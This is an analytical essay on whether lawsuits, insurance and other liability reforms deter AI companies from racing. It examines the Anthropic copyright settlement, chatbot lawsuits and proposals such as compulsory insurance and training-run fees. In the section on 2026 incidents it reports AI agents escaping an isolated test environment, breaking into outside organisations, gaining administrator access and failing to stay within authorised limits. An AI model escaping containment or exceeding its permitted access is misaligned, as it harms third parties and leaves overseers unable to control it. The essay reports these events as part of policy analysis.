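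Players in this game can get ahead only by playing unsafe more often than their rival, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in front. This could hide a tendency for people to gamble when they fall behind. An experiment that placed players ahead or behind at random would avoid this problem.

The experiment also can't show how much competition increased risk-taking, because everyone had a rival. Measuring that would require a version with a single player or a smaller prize for winning. Fernández Domingos and Han recognise this limit and warn against reading the links between one round and the next as cause and effect.

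### How close is the game to a lawsuit?

The setback resembles a judgment that bankrupts a company. The winner loses everything gained in the race but, as under limited liability, keeps any other wealth. Participants kept their fixed £2 fee and their winnings from the earlier gambling task whatever happened. Since only a winner can suffer a setback, it also resembles confiscating the prize.

But the experiment varied the chance of losing everything, not the amount at stake. Raising that chance from 60% to 90% is like making it easier for victims to prove their case, not like awarding them more money. The results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a court doubles the damages.

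The stakes were also tiny, and participants made their choices within a 20-minute session. At an AI company, lawyers, directors, lenders and insurers may spend weeks on a decision that could bankrupt it. They might notice a rise in legal risk that someone playing for £2 would ignore. But the company would also be competing for a far larger prize.

Nobody outside the game could get hurt. Some people who readily gamble with their own winnings might refuse to endanger strangers, so the experiment may exaggerate how reckless they would be in a real race. It also can't show whether liability would make them give more weight to harm to strangers. Fernández Domingos and Han list liability among the remedies that future experiments should test, along with monitoring, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns.

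### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models on the same two-player game and on versions with three to five players. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check on their results. It is more useful for its test of whether the models understood the game. Before interpreting the models' choices, the team asked them about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs.

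Models that recalled the rules well could still mistake the state of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Some changed their later choices when the team gave them the correct arithmetic or asked for answers in a different format, although the game was the same. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could also respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to their position in the race.

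A language model's choice of unsafe development is therefore poor evidence that it weighed the prize against the penalty and preferred to take the risk, and even weaker evidence of how a company's board would decide. Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. Formal models of the race often predict more danger as the number of competitors grows, but in these races the result depended on which language model was playing.

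## How have AI companies responded to large claims and serious incidents?

AI companies have faced claims larger than everything they owned, and in 2026 some of their systems broke into other organisations' computers. The companies' responses are better evidence about liability than a game played for £2. The largest claim so far came from authors whose books Anthropic had copied without paying.

### The authors' claim against Anthropic

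Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The company had downloaded about five million books from the pirate library LibGen and two million from another, PiLiMi, according to JURIST's *US federal judge certifies class action against Anthropic over AI training piracy* (2025). In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train Claude on books it had bought, but he sent the dispute over the pirated copies to trial, as Law360 reported.

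In July he certified a class, which allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other owners of the pirated books. American copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies. For five million books, the maximum would be $750 billion, which Mondaq describes as Anthropic's own calculation. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported Anthropic's request for an early appeal, estimated that the company could owe up to $1 trillion. Anthropic had been worth about $60 billion earlier that year.

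Anthropic asked Alsup to halt the case while it appealed. Anthropic (2025) warned of "potentially business-threatening" damages and said it might have to settle however strong its defence. It had some reason to exaggerate, because a company asking for a halt has to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. But Authors Alliance (2025), many of whose members were probably in the class, also thought the pressure to settle could stop higher courts from ever deciding the legal questions.

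Anthropic was particularly worried about the appeal bond, a guarantee that a losing defendant posts so that the winner gets paid if the appeal fails. It argued that a bond on a huge verdict could put it out of business. According to Mealey's *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (2025), the class of authors suing the company replied that an agreement already capped the bond at $5 billion. Judge Alsup refused to halt the case. In his *Order Denying Motion to Stay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), he called Anthropic's argument a "doomsday calculation" and wrote that if it lost big, "it will be because what it did wrong was also big".

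Within weeks, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. AI Law Wiki lists four instalments, the last due in September 2027. A new judge approved the settlement in July 2026, but several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

### Why pay if the claim is too large to collect?

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows that a claim can influence a company even if the company could never pay it in full. The maximum award for 500,000 books was $75 billion, more than Anthropic had been worth earlier in the year. If a ruinous verdict would have cost its shareholders $60 billion, settling was worthwhile as long as they thought the chance of that verdict was above 2.5%.

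A limit on how much a company can lose should still reduce what it will pay to settle. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of a $750 billion verdict. It would pay up to $75 billion to avoid the trial if it could afford the verdict, but no more than $6 billion if it had only $60 billion to lose. Anthropic paid far less than $6 billion, so both sides presumably thought the maximum award was unlikely.

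Investors continued to back Anthropic despite the case. In the same week of September 2025 that the size of the settlement became public, Anthropic announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion. The amount raised was more than eight times the settlement. Anthropic has since released several generations of models, so the case did not visibly slow it down.

The same law had not prevented the copying either. In July 2022, when an Anthropic co-founder saw that PiLiMi was ready to download, he wrote "just in time!" to his colleagues. One of them replied "zlibrary my beloved", referring to the pirate library from which PiLiMi was copied. The messages appear in the court's *Order on Class Certification*.

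Anthropic was then a young start-up, and if it had failed, the authors could have collected very little. It succeeded, and by November 2026 the $1.5 billion settlement was about 0.15% of the valuation implied by its share offering. Copying first and paying later may therefore have been a good bet, although nobody outside the company can say how much the pirated books contributed to its success. Alsup complained that Anthropic was still unable or unwilling to identify which of the books it had used for training.

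### What did Anthropic change?

Anthropic began buying and scanning printed books in 2024. The threat of lawsuits is a plausible reason, since authors had been suing OpenAI and Meta over similar copying since mid-2023. But Alsup wrote in August 2025 that the reason for the switch from pirated copies still needed explaining, and the case settled before that could happen at trial. He also found that Anthropic had kept the pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again.

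Buying books is also an unusually cheap precaution. If a printed copy costs $20, Anthropic paid 150 times that per book in the settlement. Buying all seven million would have cost $140 million, plus scanning. Buying books delays a company's next model little, if at all, whereas a company that slows down to test a dangerous model can lose its lead.

Copyright claims are easier to enforce than claims for most AI accidents. The books Anthropic took had identifiable owners, and the company's own files showed which ones it had taken. Congress had set a range of damages, so the owners did not have to prove how much money they had lost. By contrast, victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease might have to show that a particular model caused their injury.

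The harm in *Bartz* had also already happened when the authors sued, whereas a company deciding whether to risk an accident can hope to avoid one. The case is therefore good evidence that AI companies respond to a likely judgment, but weak evidence that they respond to an unlikely one.

### Lawsuits over chatbot deaths

Companies have changed products after families sued over suicides. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's estate sued. Also in September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by a talk with Sam Altman and by what the company had done since the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in October 2025 that it would stop open-ended conversations with users under 18,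 a year after the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families.

These changes came soon after lawsuits, but also after bad publicity and pressure from officials, so it is hard to say how much the prospect of damages contributed. The changes affected features and access, and none required a company to delay its next model.

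Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June 2026, claiming negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, among other things (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses both of putting speed to market ahead of users' safety. Suing a chief executive could affect how companies race because limited liability does not protect people from paying for their own wrongdoing. An executive who is not worried about the company going bankrupt might care more about a judgment against himself, if a court ever orders one.

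*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight more states filed on 14 October. The states contend that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to hurt themselves. Texas has filed a similar suit (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has sued over a school shooting. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. If the states are right, the changes OpenAI made after the Raine suit did not fix the problem.

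### Pauses after the 2026 hacking incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Both companies then stopped some of their work.

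| 2026 | Response or legal action |
|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models. Anthropic reports that it halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses more training and testing of its most capable models. The press reports that it has shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
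| 29 September | A nonprofit files the first lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. |
| October | California serves OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. |

The companies said they made these decisions because they needed better safeguards, not because they might be sued. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional protections (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

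A company's silence about lawsuits is weak evidence that it doesn't fear them, because admitting that fear might help the people suing. OpenAI had paused its training and shelved its release before anyone sued over the break-in, but this doesn't rule out liability as a reason, since companies also respond to lawsuits they expect. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection regulator, was also already investigating leading laboratories, as Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

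OpenAI also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to the courts. California alleges that agents compromised the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If so, the company needed to regain control for its own protection, and would also have had to reassure customers, investors and staff.

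The AI pauses offer no comparison group, unlike the Supreme Court's pollution ruling. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced possible lawsuits and had just lost control of agents, so it is impossible to tell from their conduct what either would have done if nobody could sue.

### A promise to pause that depended on the lead

Anthropic's policy before the incidents is closer to what the racing argument predicts. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a policy of not pausing unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

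This resembles the reasoning in the models of shared catastrophe, where stopping alone does little good if a rival continues. But a competitor catching up does not reduce the danger that an unsafe system poses to outsiders, or the damages Anthropic would owe if its own system hurt people. If expected damages had been the main influence on Anthropic's policy, the size of its lead should have mattered much less.

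Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. The two decisions are compatible because a short, partial pause costs much less than stopping development. Suppose each month of delay lowers a company's chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by one percentage point, an expected loss of $10 billion. A two-week pause then costs about $5 billion. The company would accept that cost if the pause reduced its chance of losing $100 billion in court by more than five percentage points.

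A six-month stop would cost $60 billion. To recover that through lower damages alone, it would have to reduce the chance of a $100 billion loss by 60 percentage points. So the threat of a lawsuit could persuade a racing company to fix a specific fault without affecting its longer-term pace.

OpenAI gave up more in September than the short pause in this example would require. It gave up a planned release and set no date for resuming training, while its competitors were free to continue. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, this is evidence that a company in a race will sometimes let its competitors gain on it.

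### What have the courts been asked to do?

Hugging Face itself did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. Liability depends on someone willing to bring a claim, and small companies may hesitate to sue a much richer company whose goodwill they need.

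The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, although none of the company's agents had attacked it. It is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop its technology from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

California's case is broader. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means harm to a community or a considerable number of people. He calls the break-in the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered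 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In November, no court had yet decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

California is seeking a small fine of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would owe a total of $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court used another method, for example counting every misleading statement as a separate violation.

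California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and to change its practices. A court order requiring those changes could matter much more than the fines because it could slow the company directly. If the court could enforce the order, it would also bind OpenAI even though the company could easily afford any likely fine.

OpenAI's dealings with the state are also relevant to Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages disclosure. The count of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and Bonta's complaint uses the company's published research against it. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has been transparent and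 has published detailed technical and independent reports. Even if so, other companies can see that what they reveal about their failures may become evidence in court.

### Lobbying for protection from lawsuits

In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have protected developers from claims over the worst accidents. The company would have had little reason to seek this protection if it thought liability would never cost it anything. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February, and it was still before a committee in April. According to PPC Land, OpenAI's support was a notable change, because the company had mostly fought bills it thought too restrictive.

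The state bill that OpenAI is backing would shield AI companies from lawsuits over "critical harms", such as an accident that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. These harms also include cases in which AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2026). To qualify for protection, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

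Suppose a company publishes its reports and then carelessly, but not recklessly, causes an accident. Under SB 3444's threshold, it could owe $900 million if the accident destroyed $900 million of property, and nothing if it destroyed $1.1 billion. The bill would remove liability for many disasters that a large company could afford to pay for, and would leave it little legal reason to take more care than it needed to avoid recklessness.

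OpenAI's support for the bill is evidence against the claim that AI companies expect never to pay for a catastrophe. A company that expected every catastrophe to destroy the courts would have no use for the bill. The bill would be most useful to a company after an accident that killed hundreds of people or did billions of dollars of damage but left the company in business and the courts working.

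Lobbying against liability can make sense even when the expected cost of liability is small. If a company has $100 billion to lose, a 0.01% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $10 million, which could pay for a substantial campaign in one state. The company may also want to avoid legal fees, embarrassing disclosures and nervous investors. OpenAI's lobbying therefore suggests that it wants to avoid liability, but not that it is concerned enough to change how fast it builds or releases models.

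Anthropic opposed the bill, even though it would have protected Anthropic too. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with US state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". This is consistent with the company's earlier letter to California lawmakers. Anthropic may think liability is good policy. It may also believe it is safer than its competitors and expect them to pay damages more often, so that keeping liability would give it an advantage in the race.

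## Which changes to liability could restore deterrence?

Liability may fail to deter a company in an AI race if the company expects to lose no more than it owns, or to win a prize larger than any likely judgment. It may also fail if the company's leaders think that a catastrophe would hurt them whoever caused it, or that no court could ever make them pay. Most proposals for reforming liability would collect money earlier or from more people. This can help when a company has too few assets to cover the harm or when courts are weak, but it doesn't by itself change what the company gains by getting ahead.

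### Requiring companies to hold assets or insurance

A government could require a company to hold a minimum amount of assets, or to buy liability insurance, before it releases a model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) finds that both requirements can lead companies to take more care and make better decisions about whether to do something dangerous at all. Both can also exclude a company with few assets whose product would do more good than harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Shavell (2002) states that minimum asset requirements benefit society only if the victims are not the company's customers. Many victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it, so this condition would often hold.

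In the earlier example, a company with $100 billion to lose spent $3.5 billion on precautions and left a 5% chance of an accident costing $1,000 billion. A rule requiring assets of $500 billion might keep this company out. If the company raised the money, it would have more to lose, so it would spend $11.5 billion on precautions and cut the risk to 1%.

Shavell assumes that precautions make accidents less likely. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous*, Kim and Koh study precautions that make accidents smaller. They find that the best policy could be to ban anyone who cannot pay in full. AI companies take both kinds of precaution. Testing a model can make an accident less likely, while restricting which computers it can reach limits the damage.

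Compulsory insurance can do better or much worse than an asset requirement. Suppose the company has to insure against the whole $1,000 billion. If the insurer can see the company's precautions and sets the premium accordingly, the company spends the ideal $15 billion and the risk falls to 0.5%. If the insurer can't see them, precautions don't lower the premium, so the company spends nothing on them and the risk rises to 10%. Shavell also concludes that compulsory insurance tends to encourage care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they can't.

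An insurer that couldn't see the precautions would have to charge at least $100 billion, so most companies wouldn't release the model. A company that expected to win a race for general AI might still pay.

Even accurately priced insurance does little to deter racing when the prize is large. In the earlier example of a race for $1,000 billion, going fast was worth an extra $200 billion and raised the chance of harm from 1% to 5%. Insuring against $1,000 billion of damage would cost $40 billion more for the fast strategy than for the careful one. In that example, a company able to pay its own damages still chose to race despite facing the same extra expected cost.

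Insurance helps more if leaders expect winning to put them beyond the reach of the courts. That expectation raised break-even liability from $5,000 billion to about $11,100 billion, because only losers would pay. An insurer collects its premium before anyone has won, so insurance would bring break-even liability back down to $5,000 billion. But no insurer could sell that much cover. Trout considers $20 billion the commercial limit, and for that amount of cover the fast strategy would add only $0.8 billion to the premium.

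### Will insurers cover AI companies?

Many older insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent AI". The law firm Fenwick reports that this is ending, as some insurers add wording that clarifies what they cover and others add broad exclusions. A company can therefore hold several policies and find that none of them covers a claim.

Trout thinks existing insurance policies cover most of the small AI accidents so far. Catastrophes are less likely to be covered, because policies almost always exclude losses from warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single mistake. If a data breach leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

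AI developers have more trouble finding insurance than the businesses that use their products. Insurers are more cautious about developers, according to The Stack's *You've put AI everywhere but can you insure against AI going wrong*. EconoFact cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI could not buy enough insurance for the lawsuits it might face. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A company that insures itself this way may pay its victims more promptly, but no outsider checks its precautions or charges it more for taking risks.

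Insurers hesitate partly because they have little data. But the chief executive of Testudo, a start-up that offers AI cover, told S&P Global that many insurers don't know they could be exposed to claims over injuries linked to AI.

A shortage of insurance can stop an industry even when no law requires cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that businesses routinely refuse to buy from uninsured suppliers. Its extreme example is March 2026, when insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz and shipowners found sailing there too risky. AI hasn't reached that point, since OpenAI kept releasing models after the reported shortage. If the law made insurance compulsory, a company that couldn't find cover would have to wait to release its models.

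### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurers can inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. But they can also reduce their payouts by helping a client hide evidence of negligence. Trout therefore prefers clear, strict liability, because it leaves less to dispute in court. He adds that under a negligence rule, an industry's only insurer may benefit from keeping safety standards low, because courts judge each company partly by what the others do.

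The evidence on whether insurance reduces risk is mixed. In studies that Trout cites, insurance sometimes made companies more careless about frequent, minor pollution but more careful about oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Safe drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs engineers, inspects plants regularly and sets each plant's premium partly by what they find. Trout concludes that insurers do most to reduce risk when they specialise and have a lot to lose on a few large customers.

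A law requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100 million of general cover would not create these conditions. Large developers could satisfy it through a "captive", an insurance company that covers only its owner. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes named in the law, for at least about $2 billion each. He would also ban captives and require insurers to have strong credit ratings.

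Insurers would probably refuse to sell this much cover voluntarily. They told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. Developers could then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they didn't, the government could force existing insurers to provide the cover jointly.

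At the same rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million. That is too little to affect the pace of Anthropic, whose share offering implied a value of about $1.02 trillion. The $2 billion is about 0.2% of that value, so the insurance would hardly raise what the company could lose. The main benefit would be to give an outside insurer the right to examine the company's systems and refuse cover.

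An outside estimate of the risk matters because the company that builds dangerous AI fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. An insurance premium makes the company act on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of its own, but it doesn't correct an inflated estimate of what winning the race is worth.

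Insurers may be no better at judging a technology this new. Trout finds that they have coped well with dangers they knew about. The NotPetya cyberattack cost them about $3 billion in 2017, yet cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of their premiums. But they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the lockdowns of 2020. They do have some AI incidents to study. METR documented 44 cases of misbehaving agents in a report published in May 2026, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. None was a catastrophe, so insurers can learn little from them about how often one might occur.

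Trout replies that insurers don't need precise prices. They can make cover conditional on particular safeguards, such as defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads and obeys. This condition may be hard to enforce well. The Stack reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection. Insurers can also charge by the size of a company's operations. This crude charge won't make a company more careful, but it can lead the company to release fewer systems, which is useful if the aim is to slow a race.

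### A fee for every training run

No private insurer can cover human extinction. Trout proposes a government scheme that would charge developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and surveyed experts would estimate how likely the model was to cause them. In the earlier example of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an $80 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $8 billion.

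The fee doesn't depend on courts surviving a disaster. It falls only on the company that trains the model, whereas a shared catastrophe also hurts companies that waited. It also applies to models that a company keeps for its own research. Because a company must pay the fee to train the model, the fee stops companies with little money from risking damages they could never pay.

Honest estimates are hard to get, particularly from developers who want a low fee. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, so an expert who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Trout also suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, fining people who coordinate their answers, and making independent experts the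 great majority of those surveyed.

Honest experts can still be wrong, and a large error would distort the fee as badly as Weil's punitive damages. Trout argues that a survey would at least draw on more knowledge than a jury or a government agency has alone, though he recognises that the method needs more testing.

Even a correct fee covers only the expected harm. To stop a race, the government would have to add a surcharge for the advantage the company takes from its rivals.

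Trout would spend the money partly on safety research, with a formula that favours projects supported by several developers. If one developer gave $100 million to a project, the government would add nothing. If four developers gave $25 million each, the government would add $300 million. This would give rivals a reason to pay for research that helps all of them.

### Collateral and catastrophe bonds

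A company could also put up money as collateral before releasing a model and forfeit it for breaking a safety rule, whether or not anyone gets hurt. As Tan describes it, his proposal works this way, seizing the collateral of a company that deploys without an independent certificate.

Collateral can deter a company with a much smaller sum than a judgment because the company is certain to pay it. Suppose that going fast in a race for $1,000 billion means releasing a model without a certificate. Collateral of $200 billion would cancel the gain from speed, while a judgment would have to be $5,000 billion to do the same.

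That is still a fifth of what Anthropic's share offering implied it was worth, and money held as collateral can't buy computing power. Poorer companies would probably have to drop out. A government that wants fewer companies racing might accept this, even though only the richest would remain.

A catastrophe bond covers losses with investors' money, which might seem to solve the problem. Investors pay a sum into a trust and receive interest. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, they get the money back, and if one does, the trust pays it out. Trout cites a 2020 report that Alphabet had turned to these bonds for earthquake insurance. A similar bond for AI accidents would set aside cash for victims, and the interest that investors demanded would show how dangerous they thought the company was.

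Such a bond is a poor penalty for releasing an uncertified model, because a company chooses whether to release a model, whereas Alphabet can't control an earthquake. If the company skipped certification, it would gain months on its rivals while outside investors lost their money. Investors would therefore either refuse to buy the bond or insist that the company repay them. The company itself has to bear this loss, though outside investors could cover accidents involving certified models.

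A penalty for uncertified release would also not cover models that a company uses only internally. Covering them would require certificates for internal use or for training, and inspections to check that companies had them.

### Should rivals pay?

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other leading companies should cover the remainder. Each would pay according to how risky it was, judged by things like its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman models the scheme on the American funds that pay an insurer's customers when the insurer fails.

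Victims would recover more, because five companies worth $1 trillion each could together pay about 31% of a $16 trillion disaster, compared with about 6% for one. But the company that caused the accident would lose no more than before, so it would have no new reason to spend money on precautions.

The scheme could even make racing more attractive. In Tan's example, a leader that alone has to pay 10 after a catastrophe waits to deploy until its AI is worth 3.75. If the damages are 20 and the follower has to pay the other 10, following costs as much as leading, so both players race to deploy at 1.25, just as they would with no liability. If four followers split the 10, the threshold is about 3.1. This assumes that someone else will deploy if the company waits. If each company's accidents instead add to its rivals' accidents, the company pays for its rivals' accidents whatever it does, so the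 scheme has no direct effect on its speed.

Under Friedman's scheme, by contrast, companies share the bill, which gives them a reason to watch one another and agree on safety rules. Racing changes which company wins the prize, so the companies gain nothing from it as a group. Suppose one company's racing adds four percentage points to the chance of a $1,000 billion accident, and it can pay only $100 billion. Under ordinary liability, this adds $4 billion to the industry's expected costs. Under Friedman's scheme it adds $40 billion, so an agreement to slow down would save the companies ten times as much.

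They would still need a way to enforce the agreement, since each would gain by breaking it. The nuclear industry offers an encouraging precedent. Operators that belong to its mutual insurer must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. Trout describes how the institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by showing the utility's board and the nuclear regulator warnings that had been ignored.

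American utilities, however, were not racing for a prize that only one could win. AI companies keep secret what makes their research faster, and a rival's inspector might learn it. A company could also exaggerate a competitor's dangers to hold it back. Independent inspectors would reduce both problems. Friedman would add an antitrust exemption so that companies could safely negotiate.

Making rivals pay for a company's damages could create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. But he worries that this could destroy a company that was about to make an important safety discovery, or let less scrupulous owners buy its assets. He therefore considers making rivals pay earlier, perhaps once damages pass a fixed sum.

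If rivals paid the damages beyond the first $50 billion, the company in the worked example would have only half as much to lose, so it would spend nothing on precautions and the risk would rise from 5% to 10%. Friedman suggests making the company repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of its incentive to take precautions if it survived long enough to repay them.

He also argues that limited liability already creates moral hazard at the public's expense, and that rivals are better placed than the public to reduce it. This is a good reason to prefer his scheme to leaving victims unpaid. But his suggested measures of risk, computing power and revenue, need work because they reflect a company's size. A careful company would owe as much as a reckless one of the same size.

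### Heavier liability for more general systems

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes much heavier liability for harm caused by AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, wrote it in a personal capacity. By his definitions, an autonomous system carries out long tasks without much supervision, a general one handles many kinds of work, and an intelligent one matches human experts.

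Anyone who builds or hosts a system with all three properties would face strict liability for the harm it does. Liability would also be joint and several, so victims could demand the whole sum from any responsible company, and the companies would then settle the shares among themselves. If a start-up has $100 billion and the cloud company hosting its model has $1,000 billion, victims could collect the full cost of a $1,000 billion accident.

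Unlike a rival in Friedman's scheme, a cloud company has a contract with the developer. It can demand safety tests and refuse to run a model that fails them. It might be less cautious, though, if it also owned shares in the developer and expected to profit if the developer won the race.

A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing an approved auditor or agency that its system lacked one of the three properties or was safe and controllable. Small systems would also qualify. These exemptions give companies a reason to build narrower tools. Suppose a company can earn $50 billion from a general, autonomous system that is expected to cause $40 billion of harm even with reasonable care, or $30 billion from a tool for designing drugs. It would build the general system under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care doesn't pay for the harm. Aguirre's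 rule would make it pay, leaving only $10 billion from the general system, so it would build the drug design tool instead.

If the general system also gives the company an extra 10% chance of a $1,000 billion prize, it is worth $110 billion even after the company pays for the harm, so the company builds it. Strict liability would have to cost the company more than $120 billion on average, three times the harm, to deter it. The winner-take-all prize comes from the same combination of properties on which Aguirre wants to impose the heaviest liability, so his rule is weakest against the companies most determined to build general AI.

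It could still divert companies with no realistic chance of winning, and make safer designs more profitable for everyone else. Grading by these properties also avoids a problem with writing separate rules for each sector. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that such rules fit general systems badly, because the same model can help discover drugs and break into computers (transcript on openparliament.ca).

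Companies would argue about the boundaries. A developer might call a system passive because a person has to approve each action, even if customers could easily remove that step. Aguirre's definition covers this case by counting a system as passive only if it would remain passive after modest changes.

### Making executives pay

Aguirre would also make executives and directors personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. He doubts that fines alone would matter to such large companies.

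A fine on an executive has the same problem as a judgment against the company. Suppose an executive would get 1% of a $1,000 billion prize, and going fast adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning. Speed is then worth $2 billion to the executive. If it also adds four points to the chance of an accident, and courts find gross negligence in half of those accidents, the fine would have to be $100 billion to offset that gain. Prison may be a stronger deterrent because prize money can't restore the lost years, and a company can't serve the sentence for its executives.

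Personal penalties might also discourage leaders from investigating dangers, since an executive who never saw a warning is harder to convict. Aguirre's rule partly counters this by making the company prove that its system qualifies for lighter treatment, which it could not do without testing. The law would also have to stop companies from paying their executives' fines or insuring executives against them. Trout cites research finding that insurers of directors and officers often do little to prevent misconduct.

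### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause, in which companies promise to donate part of any enormous profit, lowers break-even liability by making victory worth less. If a company in the race for $1,000 billion had promised to donate 80% of the prize, ordinary compensation for a $1,000 billion accident would be just enough to cancel the gain from speed.

A company might find this promise easy to make, because it pays nothing unless it wins. But by the time the payment came due, the company could be dominant enough to break the promise. Rivals could instead exchange shares now. Suppose two companies each own 40% of the other. The winner's original owners keep $600 billion and the loser's get $400 billion, so overtaking the rival is worth $200 billion to them instead of $1,000 billion. Break-even liability falls from $5,000 billion to about $1,670 billion, even though the original owners now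 bear only 60% of their own company's damages.

Prize-sharing also works when a catastrophe would hurt both companies. In Tan's example, promising 40% of the AI's value to the follower would raise the threshold for deployment from 1.25 to 6.25, as much as liability of 20 would. A company has less reason to go first if it would get a share of the value by waiting.

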